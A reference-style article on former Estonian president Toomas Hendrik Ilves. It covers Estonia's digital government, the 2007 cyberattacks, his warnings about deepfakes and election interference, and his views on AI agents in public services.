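# Toomas Hendrik Ilves on artificial intelligence, deepfakes and the future of democracy

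## Ilves, Estonia's digital state and his record on AI

Toomas Hendrik Ilves (born 1953) is an Estonian politician, diplomat and former journalist who served as president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016. He is known abroad for his long campaign to put the government of a country of 1.3 million people online, and for his warnings about Russian cyberattacks and election interference. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a late and small part of his public speaking. Between 2018 and September 2026 he spoke about it a handful of times, mostly in interviews, and often drew on what he had seen Estonia build or suffer.

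### Career

Ilves's parents fled Estonia in September 1944, during the Soviet takeover. He was born in Stockholm and grew up in Leonia, New Jersey. A mathematics teacher there, who was working on a doctorate, wanted to find out whether children could learn to program. She rented a teletype terminal, linked it by telephone to a mainframe some 50 kilometres away and taught her class BASIC, a simple programming language. Ilves told Lifehacker Australia that this happened in 1969, but said 1971 in *Toomas Hendrik Ilves* (2025), an episode of the Inside Reinvention podcast. As an undergraduate he earned the minimum wage programming a laboratory computer with 8 kilobytes of memory. He says the early lessons left him unafraid of technology.

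Ilves studied at Columbia University and took a master's degree in psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the World Economic Forum's *Toomas Hendrik Ilves*. He then joined Radio Free Europe, the American-funded station that broadcast from Munich to communist Eastern Europe, and ran its Estonian service from 1988. Estonia regained its independence in 1991 and sent him to Washington as ambassador in 1993. He became foreign minister in 1996, left in 1998, and soon returned to serve until 2002, according to GovTech Brasil's *Toomas Hendrik Ilves* (2018). He then served in the Estonian Parliament and later the European Parliament. He was elected president in 2006 and re-elected in 2011.

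The Estonian president has no executive power, which affects how much credit Ilves should get for the digital state. When Lifehacker Australia asked him about his changes to government policy, he answered, "I didn't really change it, I just nudged it."

After leaving office, Ilves held fellowships at Stanford University until 2020, when he became visiting professor of democracy in the digital age at the University of Tartu. The Warsaw Security Forum's biography, *Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, also lists his work for the World Bank. He co-chaired the advisory panel for the bank's 2016 report on digital technology and development, and joined its advisory council on identification in 2017. In 2018 he joined the Kofi Annan Foundation's commission on elections and democracy in the digital age. An article in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, *Irresponsabilidade dos robôs de IA é um problema técnico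 difícil* (2026), describes him as a consultant to the World Bank on digitising the public sector, but its photo caption wrongly calls him the bank's president.

### How Estonia went online

Ilves's campaign to digitize Estonia began with the country's poverty. By his figures, Estonia's output per person in 1992 was about 2,800 dollars, against nearly 24,000 in Finland, and even if Estonia had grown very fast, the gap in dollars would have kept widening for years. In 1993 he bought a copy of Mosaic, an early web browser, and decided that the internet was the one field in which Estonia had not fallen behind, because hardly any country had started. In *Digitizing democracy*, Ilves (2024) added that digital systems could increase the "functional size" of a very small nation.

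Ilves proposed putting connected computers in every school. The programme, called Tiger Leap, started at the end of 1996 with the backing of the education minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, and the president, Lennart Meri. The state and the municipalities each paid half the cost, because Ilves believed that people neglect what they get for nothing. He also counted on envy between neighbouring towns. The teachers' union newspaper attacked him week after week. He says he had expected this because few teachers could program, and that he wanted to reach the children because they would learn without expert teaching. By 1998 or 1999 all schools were online. A separate programme with the banks taught older people, mainly in the countryside, to use computers, and town halls offered free terminals to those who could not afford a computer.

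Tiger Leap produced users but gave them no secure way to deal with the state. The IMF's *Estonia's Remarkable Digital Transformation* (2018) names Ilves as a key architect of the whole programme. Ilves gives himself less credit, saying that he started things off and "much smarter people" worked out the identity system and the architecture.

A digital identity is a state-issued electronic credential that lets a person prove who they are and sign documents online. Ilves explained the security case for it in UkraineWorld's *Digital Society, Cybersecurity, And Anti-Disinformation* (2018). An attacker with enough computing power can guess any password, and text messages carrying a confirmation code are easy to intercept. The Estonian credential therefore requires both a chip, on a card or in a phone, and a number, so a thief who has only one cannot use it. The chip also encrypts the connection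 to the service. The law recognises signatures made with the credential, so a holder can sign a contract from anywhere. Ilves once signed one with his bank from Paraguay, within a 24-hour deadline.

The other half of the design is X-Road, the open-source data exchange layer through which Estonian registers and services query one another securely. Each register keeps its own records, and services request data from the register that holds it rather than from a master database. Rules limit who can see which data. A police officer, for example, can look up a person's police record and address, but not their health data. Some queries need only a yes or no answer, as when an official checks whether somebody has had a required vaccination.

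Ilves likes to contrast this with the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which had kept federal employees' records in one place. He says an intruder in Estonia would at worst obtain a single "cell", such as one person's health record. That is too hopeful as a general rule. Separate registers stop one break-in from exposing all the state's data, but each register still covers many people, and how much an intruder could take depends on the protection inside it.

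The registration of a birth shows the parts working together. As e-Estonia's *President Toomas Hendrik Ilves* describes it, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The hospital's system automatically notifies the Population Register that a child has been born.
2. The parents go online and confirm the child's name and other details.
3. The state assigns the child a personal identification number.
4. The child's details pass automatically to the Health Insurance Fund and to the municipality where the parents live.

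The parents act only at the second step. Before the change, they had to visit several offices, "often during bad weather in February", as Ilves put it. Data now passes between the registers instead, and the identification number lets each register attach its record to the right child. The municipality can use the record again years later, and Ilves describes parents receiving an email when the child is due to start school.

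This rests on the "once only" rule, under which the government may not ask a person for information it already has. Ilves sees the rule as one result of a larger change in how offices work. A paper file goes from one agency to the next and waits at each. A founder who wants to register a company may need clearance on taxes, fines and alimony from different offices, and in one country he knew of, the process took a year and a half. With digital registers, all those checks can run at the same time.

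None of this required much invention. The chip card dated from the 1970s, and Ilves told the IMF (2018) that other countries lacked "political will, policy, laws and regulations, in that order." By his estimate, Estonia spent three or four years working out which official could see which data and under what conditions. In 2026 he told Folha de S.Paulo that the digital processes save the country 2% of its gross domestic product each year. The newspaper also reports that 25 other countries now have platforms based on Estonia's.

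### The 2007 cyberattacks

A state that runs online is also more vulnerable to cyberattacks. In spring 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet-era statue from central Tallinn to a military cemetery. Russian officials protested, and there were riots in Estonia. Shortly afterwards Ilves could not open the websites of the president's office, the government, the banks or the newspapers. He described this in Frontline's *Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, an interview recorded in June 2017 for American public television.

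The attackers used distributed denial of service, directing a very large number of infected personal computers to send requests to the same few addresses until the servers could no longer respond. This method does not steal or alter data, but it kept Estonians from their bank accounts and the news. The country had rehearsed for something similar because it feared that hackers would disrupt an online vote two months earlier, but that exercise assumed an attack on one system, and the real attack hit many systems at once. The attack lasted about three weeks.

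Estonia's computer emergency team later showed Ilves a graph of the traffic. It rose sharply at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the start of 9 May, the day Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War, and dropped exactly 24 hours later. Ilves had expected a gradual rise and fall. Criminal gangs rent out networks of infected computers by the day, and the specialists told him that the money had run out. He has called the arrangement "a unique form of public-private partnership".

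The graph is good evidence that somebody paid, and it is hard to reconcile with the Russian claim of a spontaneous protest by citizens, but it does not show who paid. To identify them, Ilves relies on his belief that nobody in the Russian state would act on their own initiative in such a matter, and on the 2008 attacks on Georgia, when the same methods accompanied a Russian invasion. The Russian government denied involvement.

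Ilves concluded from the episode that a cyberattack can be a continuation of policy by other means, as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz defined war, and that politicians are slow to treat digital harm as real. Estonia had urged NATO to pay more attention to the subject since joining in 2004 and had, in his words, "kind of got the brush-off". After the attacks, NATO agreed to set up a cybersecurity centre in Estonia. The Munich Security Conference, the main annual gathering of Western defence officials, did not hold a panel on cyber issues until 2011.

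Estonia meanwhile strengthened its protection of data integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered a record without authority. Ilves uses his blood type to explain how this differs from privacy. Its publication would be a nuisance, but a secret change to it in the hospital's records could kill him. He told Folha de S.Paulo that Estonia put its critical national data on a modified blockchain, a ledger designed to reveal tampering, in 2008. Estonia also keeps a live copy of those data on a server in Luxembourg that has the legal status of an embassy, so that the state could survive an invasion or a natural disaster.

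Some years later, Ilves made a broader argument to a cybersecurity audience in Helsinki. The Stack's *Liberal democracies face existential threat from authoritarian states* reports him as saying that the digital domain had become part of a conflict between liberal democracy and autocracy, and that "it's not clear that we're going to win". Its account of the speech does not mention AI.

### His known statements on AI

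Ilves is known to have spoken about AI, or was announced by an organiser as a speaker on it, on the following occasions between 2018 and 2026. Interviews are listed by publication date.

- 18 June 2018, interview, UkraineWorld: he warned that fabricated videos could show politicians taking bribes or having sex.
- 20 May 2022, conference keynote, Tartu: the University of Tartu announced him as keynote speaker at a conference on disinformation, including the part AI plays in it.
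- Probably 2025, interview, e-Estonia: he said that Europe would not become an AI power like the United States or China, and that Estonia should apply AI to public services.
- 13 May, evidently 2025, lecture, Tartu: the announcement, the University of Tartu's *Public lecture on Digital Governance in the Age of AI*, gives the theme only.
- May 2025, public conversation with his son Luukas Ilves, e-Governance Conference (2025): the subject was AI-driven digital government.
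- 21 May 2025, interview, CEPA's *Europe’s Tech Challenge*: he criticised the European Union's AI Act for starting from prohibitions.
- 21–23 May 2025, panel, Latitude59 technology conference, Tallinn: ComplexDiscovery's *At Latitude59, Estonia Challenges Europe* (2025) quotes him as saying of Europe, "we can build differently".
- 16 September 2025, podcast, Inside Reinvention: he described uses of AI in tax and health services, and the danger of applying it to pooled government data.
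- 15 September 2026, remarks at a cybersecurity event in Cancún, Folha de S.Paulo: he called for accountability for AI agents after an incident involving OpenAI's.

The e-Estonia interview is undated, but it mentions divorce as the latest service to go online. Ilves said in the September 2025 podcast that online divorce had become possible on 1 January of that year, so the interview most likely dates from 2025. The interview by CEPA, a Washington research institute on transatlantic affairs, is also undated, but Ground News' *Europe's Tech Challenge* (2025) gives the day.

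The entries vary in how well they document his views. The 2022 keynote and the Tartu lecture each have an announcement but no text. The conversation with his son Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, has slides under both names. *What’s next?* (Ilves and Ilves, 2025) describes a state that hands much of its routine work to AI agents, but it doesn't separate the father's views from the son's. That leaves six occasions with words attributable to Toomas Hendrik Ilves alone, four of them probably from a single year, and the reliability of these records also varies. Folha de S.Paulo printed his remarks in Portuguese. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, worked from staff notes and discloses that it used generative AI in preparing the article. The podcast is the best source for his reasoning because it has a full, though unpolished, transcript.

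AI is also largely absent from interviews where one might look for it. In Mathiesen and Treufeld's long *Interview with Toomas Hendrik Ilves* (2025), conducted that December, he talked about Russia, defence spending and European reform. Estonian World's *Toomas Hendrik Ilves* reports an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster in which he discussed Europe's failure to face the breakdown in relations with the United States. In the Lifehacker Australia interview, from about 2019 to judge by its reference to Brexit, he mentioned machine learning once, saying it was not yet available when professors had to sort citizens' proposals for political reform by hand.

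The nine entries include no posts from his social media accounts and no interviews given in Estonian. He may well have said more about AI there, so the list may be incomplete.

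## Deepfakes, disinformation and elections

### The 2018 warning

Ilves's first known warning about AI concerned deepfakes, which are video, images or sound made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. He spoke about them briefly in a June 2018 interview with UkraineWorld, saying that "one can make videos, and they look very real", and that a faker could show politicians taking money or having sex.

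In the same interview, Ilves said Russia was using Ukraine in 2016–20 as a testing ground, much as Germany had used Spain in 1936–39 to try out its Stuka dive bomber, notably on the town of Guernica. The interviewer extended the comparison to deepfakes. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Toomas Hendrik Ilves* (2017), written for a US Senate subcommittee, uses the heading "The new weapon" for information technology as a whole, and Ilves did not apply the phrase to deepfakes.

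The Spanish comparison fits the attacks on Ukraine's power grid better than it fits deepfakes. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) found that synthetic audio was relatively uncommon in Russian operations against Ukraine during the first year of the full-scale invasion, but that this began to change in the second. By then, politicians elsewhere had campaigned with deepfakes. *Artificial Intelligence and elections* (Kreps, 2025) describes videos that India's Bharatiya Janata Party made in 2020, in which one of its politicians, Manoj Tiwari, appeared to speak languages he does not know.

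Ilves raised deepfakes again in a lecture at the University of Toronto on 13 April 2019. Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-American newspaper, reports that he listed increasingly sophisticated deepfake videos among the new means of attack, alongside automated accounts (bots) and doxing. The wording is the reporter's and needs some care, because it defines doxing as creating false documents, whereas Ilves uses the term for publishing private or stolen ones.

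### How the technology has changed

The face-swapping programs of 2018 mostly relied on a type of neural network called an autoencoder. It has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short numerical description, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that description. A faker worked as follows:

1. Collect many pictures of an actor and of the politician.
2. Train one shared encoder on both faces, so that it learns to describe what they have in common, such as expression and the angle of the head.
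3. Train a separate decoder for each face.
4. Run each frame of the actor's film through the shared encoder and then through the politician's decoder.
5. Paste the resulting face, which has the politician's features and the actor's expression, back into the frame.

Another method, the generative adversarial network, trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images, the other learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* treats the method's arrival in 2014 as a landmark, but notes that making a deepfake still took coding skill and specialised hardware.

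A face swap changed only the face, so to show a minister taking a bribe, a faker needed film of somebody taking an envelope, and a mimic if the minister had to speak. Voice cloning has removed the need for a mimic, because a model learns the sound of a voice from recordings and then reads out any text in it. DFRLab examined an altered Fox News interview in which Russian sources used a faked voice of the Texas governor, Greg Abbott. The false words played while Abbott was off screen, so nobody had to match his lips to the sound.

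Faking a video no longer requires an actor, because video generators can produce a whole scene from a written description or a photograph. This makes the two scenes Ilves described in 2018 easy to create. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *AI and election interference*, individual users can now produce credible images, videos and voice recordings in seconds, which once required advanced technology.

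### The steps of the argument

Ilves has not set out a complete argument about deepfakes, so his position has to be pieced together from his 2018 warning and his statements on disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread to deceive.

1. **Deepfakes convince people.** Ilves states that the videos look very real. That viewers will therefore believe them is a reconstruction, though a short step from his words.
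2. **Platforms spread them without editors.** He states this about false news stories. Its application to deepfakes is a reconstruction.
3. **Votes or public trust shift.** He has claimed that Russian manipulation affected results in 2016. He has not claimed it of deepfakes, and the version about trust comes mainly from other people.
4. **A hostile state gains what once took force.** He states this repeatedly, about interference in elections generally.

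Ilves (2018) sets out the second step most fully in an essay for a Facebook series on social media and democracy, where he compares the present with the Cold War. During the Cold War, editors checked stories because they feared libel suits and the loss of their paper's reputation. The false claim that the CIA had created HIV took months to travel from a provincial Indian communist newspaper to Europe, and it never caught on there. Today a user can share a false story in a fraction of a second, and friends may take the share itself as confirmation. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *President Ilves Discusses the Dangers of Fake News* quotes him as saying that social media "creates a news outlet without oversight".

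According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia’s Cyberattacks Put Transatlantic Security in ‘a Whole Different Light’*, Ilves said in a lecture in Washington on 9 February 2017 that an attacker does not need tanks, or even an attack on the power grid, "if you can hack the elections and change the policies of a country". He counted stolen emails and false news as election hacking, along with breaking into voting systems. In his Senate testimony, he said that democracies cannot reply in kind, because an authoritarian government counts its own votes and controls its own media.

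### Evidence from recent elections

There is now little doubt that deepfakes look real, but whether people believe them depends on more than picture quality. In March 2022 a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Facebook removed it after users reported it, but by then it had hundreds of thousands of views, according to Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators. The number of views does not show how many people believed the deepfake, and Zelenskyy rebutted it almost at once with a video recorded on a Kyiv street.

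Fake videos can also be made without AI. DFRLab describes a clip that purported to show Ukrainian soldiers firing at a woman and child. Researchers traced the location to Russian-held territory, where actors had put on Ukrainian uniforms. A deepfake adds the face or voice of a recognisable person.

Ilves's account of Estonia suggests that fakes may not work equally well everywhere. In a conversation with the American interviewer Charlie Rose, which Estonia.ee published, he said that Estonia had seen few cases of anyone taking political disinformation seriously, though the problem had been "a little worse with vaccinations". He said Estonians monitor such material closely and make it public. This is an example of democratic resilience, a democracy's ability to keep its elections, institutions and public trust working under attack.

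The claim about platforms has better support. CIVICUS calls social media the main carrier of deepfake disinformation and reports that AI-generated content increased in more than 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024–2025. Moderation was particularly uneven in languages other than English, for instance in Ecuador and Namibia. However, the 80% figure is a share of countries and doesn't measure how many voters in each saw a deepfake.

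Chatbots now offer another route around editors, one that Ilves did not foresee in 2018. Researchers at NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga put 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 to four AI applications. They asked in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks before and after the vote, and collected 18,263 answers. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited at least one source of each kind:

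| Language of the question | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Source directly owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

These figures measure exposure to sources, not whether anyone changed their vote, and a source may be accurate on the point it is cited for. They do show that material from hostile states can reach voters without a deepfake or a social media account.

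The link to votes is much weaker, and Ilves has been inconsistent about it. In his 2018 essay he wrote that "we cannot say for certain that such sites altered anyone's vote". In a later podcast, Literary Hub's *Is There Still a Chance Digital Innovation Can Improve Democracy?*, he said that Russian manipulation had been enough to make a difference to the result of the 2016 US election. He argued that Russia had promoted the third-party candidate Jill Stein, and that her votes added to Hillary Clinton's would have beaten Donald Trump in Wisconsin, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Clinton in fact won Minnesota. His sum is right for the other three states, but his conclusion also requires that enough of Stein's voters chose her because of Russian messages and would otherwise have turned out for Clinton, and the vote totals cannot establish either.

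Ilves has also reported his favourite statistic inconsistently. The essay correctly describes a BuzzFeed comparison of leading stories, in which the top false ones drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook before the 2016 election and the top ones from major news outlets drew 7.3 million. In *Ilves at CyCon 2018*, a speech to a NATO cybersecurity conference in Tallinn, Ilves (2018) described these figures as 8.7 million false stories and "only" 7.3 million genuine ones. This wording implies that false news outweighed real news overall, which a comparison of the most popular stories cannot show.

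For elections since 2024, researchers have mostly counted fakes rather than measured their effects. IVADO's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025) cites a Digital Forensic Research Lab study of Brazil's October 2024 elections, which found that local politicians or their supporters used AI at least 75 times in the six months before the vote to make images, sound or video that promoted themselves or damaged opponents. Five women candidates were victims of deepfake pornography. Ilves had predicted something close to this, but he was talking about Russia, and these fakes came from domestic rivals.

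Romania is the strongest case for an effect on an election. Its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, two days before the run-off. Dhirani and Zafar (2025), in *Democratic Crisis*, report that, according to declassified intelligence, nearly 800 dormant TikTok accounts linked to Russian operators had become active again to promote the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu, while 25,000 new accounts spread fabricated content. These numbers indicate a large effort to give a candidate reach, but they do not separate the effect of deepfakes from that of fake accounts and ordinary posts, or measure how many votes the campaign won.

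Observers disagree about how much to infer from such cases. Officials and experts cited in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy* said that AI had begun to affect election results for the first time. The digital rights group Access Now, quoted by CIVICUS, calls the distinct effect of generative AI on elections "as-yet-unproven" and considers sexual deepfakes a more clearly established harm. *Personalising fakes* (Nehring, 2025) finds that there is still little empirical knowledge of the effects of AI disinformation. On the published evidence, it is reasonable to believe that deepfakes could decide a close election, but nobody has shown that they have.

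One reply is that damage to trust matters even if no votes change. Sam Gregory of Witness, which specialises in detecting manipulated content, made this point after the Zelenskyy deepfake, in a comment quoted by Taran. Once people know that video can be faked, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, and the burden of proof falls on whoever says it is real. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Applied to Ilves's example, it would help a politician who really was filmed taking a bribe.

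Trust can also suffer when an election is annulled after people have voted, as happened in Romania, regardless of how many voters the campaign had persuaded. Ilves anticipated something like this in 2018, when he wrote that the effects of social media might appear less in elections themselves than in how governments react to the threat. Still, the argument from trust is easy to take too far. Nehring points out that uncertainty about AI disinformation itself feeds fear and mistrust. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes can therefore cause some of the damage they predict.

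Ample evidence shows that hostile states keep trying to influence elections. ta3's *Falošní mŕtvi vojaci NATO či väzby na Epsteina* (2026) describes Russian-linked campaigns before the 2026 elections in Estonia and Latvia. As well as targeting particular politicians, they exploited fears about war, NATO, drones and border security, and mixed real events with invented claims. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate*, the Russian-linked group Storm-1516 used deepfakes and manipulated voices in August 2026 against Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely candidate in France's 2027 presidential election.

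It is unclear whether digital interference can replace military force. In his Tallinn speech, Ilves asked why an adversary would intervene militarily if it could put a friendly candidate in office by digital means. His examples were a victory for Marine Le Pen in France and a defeat for Angela Merkel in Germany in 2017, neither of which happened. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, after years of using it as the testing ground he had described. A passage in his Senate testimony has held up better. In it, he described disinformation, hacking and missiles as parts of a single strategy, with the choice among them depending on the place.

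### The Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity

In 2018 Ilves joined a commission that addressed deepfakes. The Berggruen Institute's *The Trans-Atlantic Commission on Election Integrity* lists him among the commission's members and advisers and reports that it was launched in Copenhagen that June. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, led it. Joe Biden, then out of office, was also a member.

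In its opening statement, the Commission said governments were preparing "for the last disinformation campaign, rather than the next" (The Washington Times, 2018). It recommended cooperating with technology companies and creating task forces to monitor important elections, beginning in the Western Balkans and Ukraine. It also asked campaigns to sign a Pledge for Election Integrity and promoted policies on deepfakes, according to the DISARM Framework's *G000019 Alliance of Democracies*.

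The Irish Times' *Election meddling to become more sophisticated, forum hears*, a report on the Commission at the Paris Peace Forum, opens with a faked recording in which Donald Trump's voice announces a nuclear strike on Russia and tells Americans to make peace with God. The Commission later took on two fellows to work on deepfakes and disinformation. The Aspen Institute's *Transatlantic Commission taps Aspen Tech Policy Hub fellows to fight deepfakes* reports Rasmussen's warning at the time that deepfake technology was ready to multiply the damage.

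Ilves's membership shows that he supported the Commission's general purpose, but none of these accounts attributes a remark on deepfakes to him. The Commission's recommendations are evidence of what the group agreed, not of his own reasoning.

### Remedies and the case against anonymity

Ilves's remedies address disinformation in general, and most target the people behind it. In UkraineWorld's paraphrase, he proposes ridiculing Russian propaganda and pointing out its absurdity. He rejects answering with lies, arguing in *We need a global league to protect against cyberthreats to democracy* that this would only bring democracies down to Russia's level and lead to greater repression there.

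He would instead put pressure on the Russian elite by restricting their access to the West. In 2018 he told UkraineWorld that "transparency and strong anti-money laundering is a solution", and that Russians who buy Western property should have to reveal who they are and where their income comes from. He also said, "Don't give them visas." He expected this to hurt because, according to his Senate testimony, members of authoritarian elites like to holiday in the West and keep their money where courts protect it. His example was Vladimir Pekhtin, who chaired the ethics committee of the Russian parliament and sponsored a ban on foreign property while owning luxury property in Miami.

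Such measures penalize interference without restricting speech, which is their main attraction. They depend on identifying the culprit, and they would have done nothing about the Brazilian fakes. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze Russian assets and barred many Russian officials from entry, but Russian-linked campaigns continued. The campaigns might have been larger without the sanctions, but the fact that they continued counts against treating sanctions as a solution.

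The most contentious remedy is to replace anonymity with verified identity. There is little evidence that Ilves supports it. Literary Hub summarises the podcast as covering how an end to anonymity gives citizens more power, but the published extract does not include his words on the point. The idea would fit his faith in Estonia's digital identity. A platform could require each user to prove with a state-issued credential that the account belongs to a real person, so that one operator could no longer run thousands of accounts.

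In his 2018 essay, Ilves cited a NATO finding that bots had produced 84% of Russian-language Twitter messages about the alliance's presence in Eastern Europe. He also told UkraineWorld that Russians in St Petersburg had set up two Facebook pages, one for white nationalists and one for black Americans, and called both groups to the same place in Texas at the same time. Verifying users' identities would have made both operations harder. It would not stop a real person from sharing a deepfake under their own name, and criminals could buy or steal verified accounts.

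The free-speech objection is that anonymity also protects dissidents, whistleblowers and people who fear their employer or family. Ilves gave grounds for a strong form of this objection in his own essay, where he warned that illiberal governments copy sections of Western laws to deflect criticism. He noted that the Russian parliament had already introduced a bill modelled on Germany's law against illegal online content. A democratic rule tying every account to a legal identity would be even more useful to such a government.

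Ilves's answer to privacy concerns works for public records. He told Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, that Estonia logs every access to medical records, and that he once caught a journalist looking through his property records because the system showed him who had viewed them. A log helps citizens detect misuse after it happens, but someone who posts criticism of the government needs to prevent it from learning their name at all.

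A milder design would let users prove that they are real people without revealing their names to the platform or to other users. That would limit mass-produced accounts and preserve some anonymity, provided that nobody secretly linked the credential to the posts. Investigators can also trace coordinated manipulation to its source without any identity rule, and CIVICUS describes how they do so using metadata, language patterns and maps of account networks. Because deepfakes have no proven effect on election results so far, such investigations are easier to justify than requiring every user to identify themselves.

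### Democracies against autocracies

Ilves sees all this as part of the contest between liberal democracy and autocracy that he described to cybersecurity experts in Helsinki, at the security company WithSecure's Sphere conference. Delano dates the conference to 28–29 May without giving a year. It was almost certainly 2024, because WithSecure took its name in 2022, 28 May fell on a weekend in 2022 and 2023, and The Stack's report of the speech was online by January 2025.

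He complained in Helsinki that democracies were "competing with each other rather than with the adversaries". He said that NATO and the European Union do not share information, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency has too few staff to respond to serious attacks. SC Magazine UK's *Former Estonia President Talks Broken Collaboration and 'Useless' Response and Intelligence Capabilities* adds that he named the Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds attacks as examples. That account does not mention AI either. He discussed AI with Delano before the conference, but only as a way to improve public services.

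In response, Ilves proposes an alliance of democracies that would admit countries anywhere in the world based on their elections, rule of law and protection of rights. He argued in Tallinn in May 2018 that distance no longer protects anyone, so Australia, Chile and Estonia are equally vulnerable. The Latvian chatbot study suggests that vulnerability to disinformation still varies, since exposure differed more than eightfold between questions in Russian and in Latvian. Countries with many Russian speakers face more of this particular threat, and an alliance would have to persuade distant members to pay for defences they need less.

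Ilves also mentioned AI briefly in the Tallinn speech, three weeks before the deepfake warning. He passed on a suggestion by Jared Cohen, then head of Google's Jigsaw unit, that countries with greater machine-learning capacity could offer AI-based cyber-defence to those with less. In return, the countries under attack would supply data from the attacks, which would improve the AI.

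## AI in government services

Ilves is most hopeful about AI in citizens' routine dealings with the state. Estonia has put its services online, but people still have to find out which ones they need. "You can now go from government office to office from your desk," he told e-Estonia, adding that the goal should be to offer people "better solutions to their problems". With AI, a person would describe the problem once and the system would handle the rest.

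### The tree permit

In September 2026, Ilves gave Folha de S.Paulo the example of a person who needs a permit to cut down a tree. The person tells an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as filing forms or querying databases. The agent deals with the bureaucracy and delivers the permit. Ilves did not say which registers the agent would consult or who would decide whether to grant the permit, but Estonia's felling rules suggest how the process could work.

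According to the Environmental Board's *Forest notification and forest register*, felling a single tree in a densely populated area requires the local government's consent. For felling that requires a forest notification, the Board itself checks the notification within 15 working days. For a tree in a town garden, an agent would probably have to:

1. Confirm the person's identity with their digital identity, and query the property register over X-Road to see whether they own the land.
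2. Work out from the location which authority is responsible.
3. Check whether the tree or the site is protected. The Nature Conservation Act, published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, covers protected areas and species, individual natural objects, and objects protected by a municipality.
4. Establish why the tree has to go, from a photograph or an inspection.
5. Send the application to the authority and return the permit, with its conditions, to the applicant.

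The third step can reveal something the owner did not expect. In one reply to a forest owner, the Environmental Board (Keskkonnaamet) pointed out that the plot lay in a white-tailed eagle habitat listed in the state's nature information system.

A felling permit can be very short. *Raieluba Lossi 17* (2024), issued by the Tartu city government, allows the owner to fell one elm and requires them to work safely and clear up afterwards. It gives the reason in a single word, meaning that the tree had dried out. The reason is the hardest part to automate, because property and nature registers do not show whether a particular elm has died.

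Local governments currently decide whether to grant tree-felling permits. In Tallinn, an official draws up the permit in the city's felling database, according to the database's statute, *Tallinna raielubade andmekogu põhimäärus* (Riigi Teataja). Ilves's description fits both an agent that only prepares the application and one that grants the permit itself. The second would save more work, but a mistake by the agent could then lead to a protected tree being felled.

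An ordinary program can do much of this without AI by querying registers in a fixed order, as Estonia's birth registration already does. AI would help mainly by turning a request in plain language into the right application and by interpreting evidence such as a photograph.

### Using AI made elsewhere

Ilves does not expect Estonia to develop the underlying AI. He told e-Estonia that neither Estonia nor Europe as a whole would ever match China and the United States, "simply because not enough money has been invested in it". He said Estonia should instead build something new on technology from abroad, as it had with X-Road and Skype. This makes sense for such a small country, and Estonia already has the connected registers and legal rules that AI government services need.

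Estonia's X-Road is a poor precedent for governments renting AI from a company. Folha de S.Paulo reports that Estonian technicians built the system on open-source code, and that countries with platforms based on it do not depend on large technology companies. A government can inspect open-source software and keep running it even if the original developer disappears. If a government uses a commercial AI model over the internet, the supplier can change the model, raise the price or cut off access.

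In Tallinn University of Technology's *AI at the gates* (2025), researcher Maksim Jenihhin called technological dependence a serious national risk that could grow quickly in a crisis, and said that a lack of advanced chips could stall Estonian development. He recommended open language models and open chip designs. His colleague Tauno Otto thought a small state could gain some independence in software by using EU resources to build its own tailored models. An open model on Estonian servers would keep working if a supplier withdrew, but it would still run on foreign chips and need skilled people to maintain it.

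Language is another reason not to rely entirely on foreign products. Estonian World's *Tallinn Digital Summit 2025* (2025) reports that linguists and engineers at an October 2025 conference described work on training large language models in Estonian, so that people could use public-service chatbots in their own language.

Ilves did not discuss dependence on AI suppliers in the e-Estonia interview, although he has spoken elsewhere about the breakdown in Europe's relations with the United States. Estonia already keeps a backup server in Luxembourg in case it loses its own machines. It could prepare for the loss of an AI supplier in the same way, by keeping an open model in reserve and retaining officials who can process applications by hand. His approach is reasonable if the country takes those precautions.

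### Privacy and data integrity

An AI agent's decisions can only be as good as the records it reads. Ilves has long argued that people worry too much about who can see their data and too little about who can change them. In *Blockchains for Governmental Services*, Martinovic, Kello and Sluganovic (2017) call the first concern confidentiality, which they equate with privacy in this context, and the second integrity.

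Ilves told Folha de S.Paulo that the public worries about privacy, but that data integrity is a matter of life and death. His example is his blood type, which is harmless to publish but dangerous to alter. He was making this argument well before he spoke about AI. Tere's *Ilves* (2013) reports that he warned a technology forum in Vilnius that false data could damage infrastructure or endanger lives. According to EWR's *Ilves defined today’s most acute cyber problems* (2016), he also raised availability at a Munich event in 2016, meaning that people can reach data when they need them. The 2007 attacks on Estonia targeted availability.

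The blood type example favours Ilves's argument because few people would mind if theirs became known. People would mind more about a psychiatric diagnosis, or about their address if they were hiding from a violent partner. A hospital can restore an altered record from a copy, but nobody can make a leaked one secret again. Priisalu and Ottis (2017), in *Personal control of privacy and data*, treat integrity and availability as necessary parts of protecting privacy and do not rank privacy against integrity.

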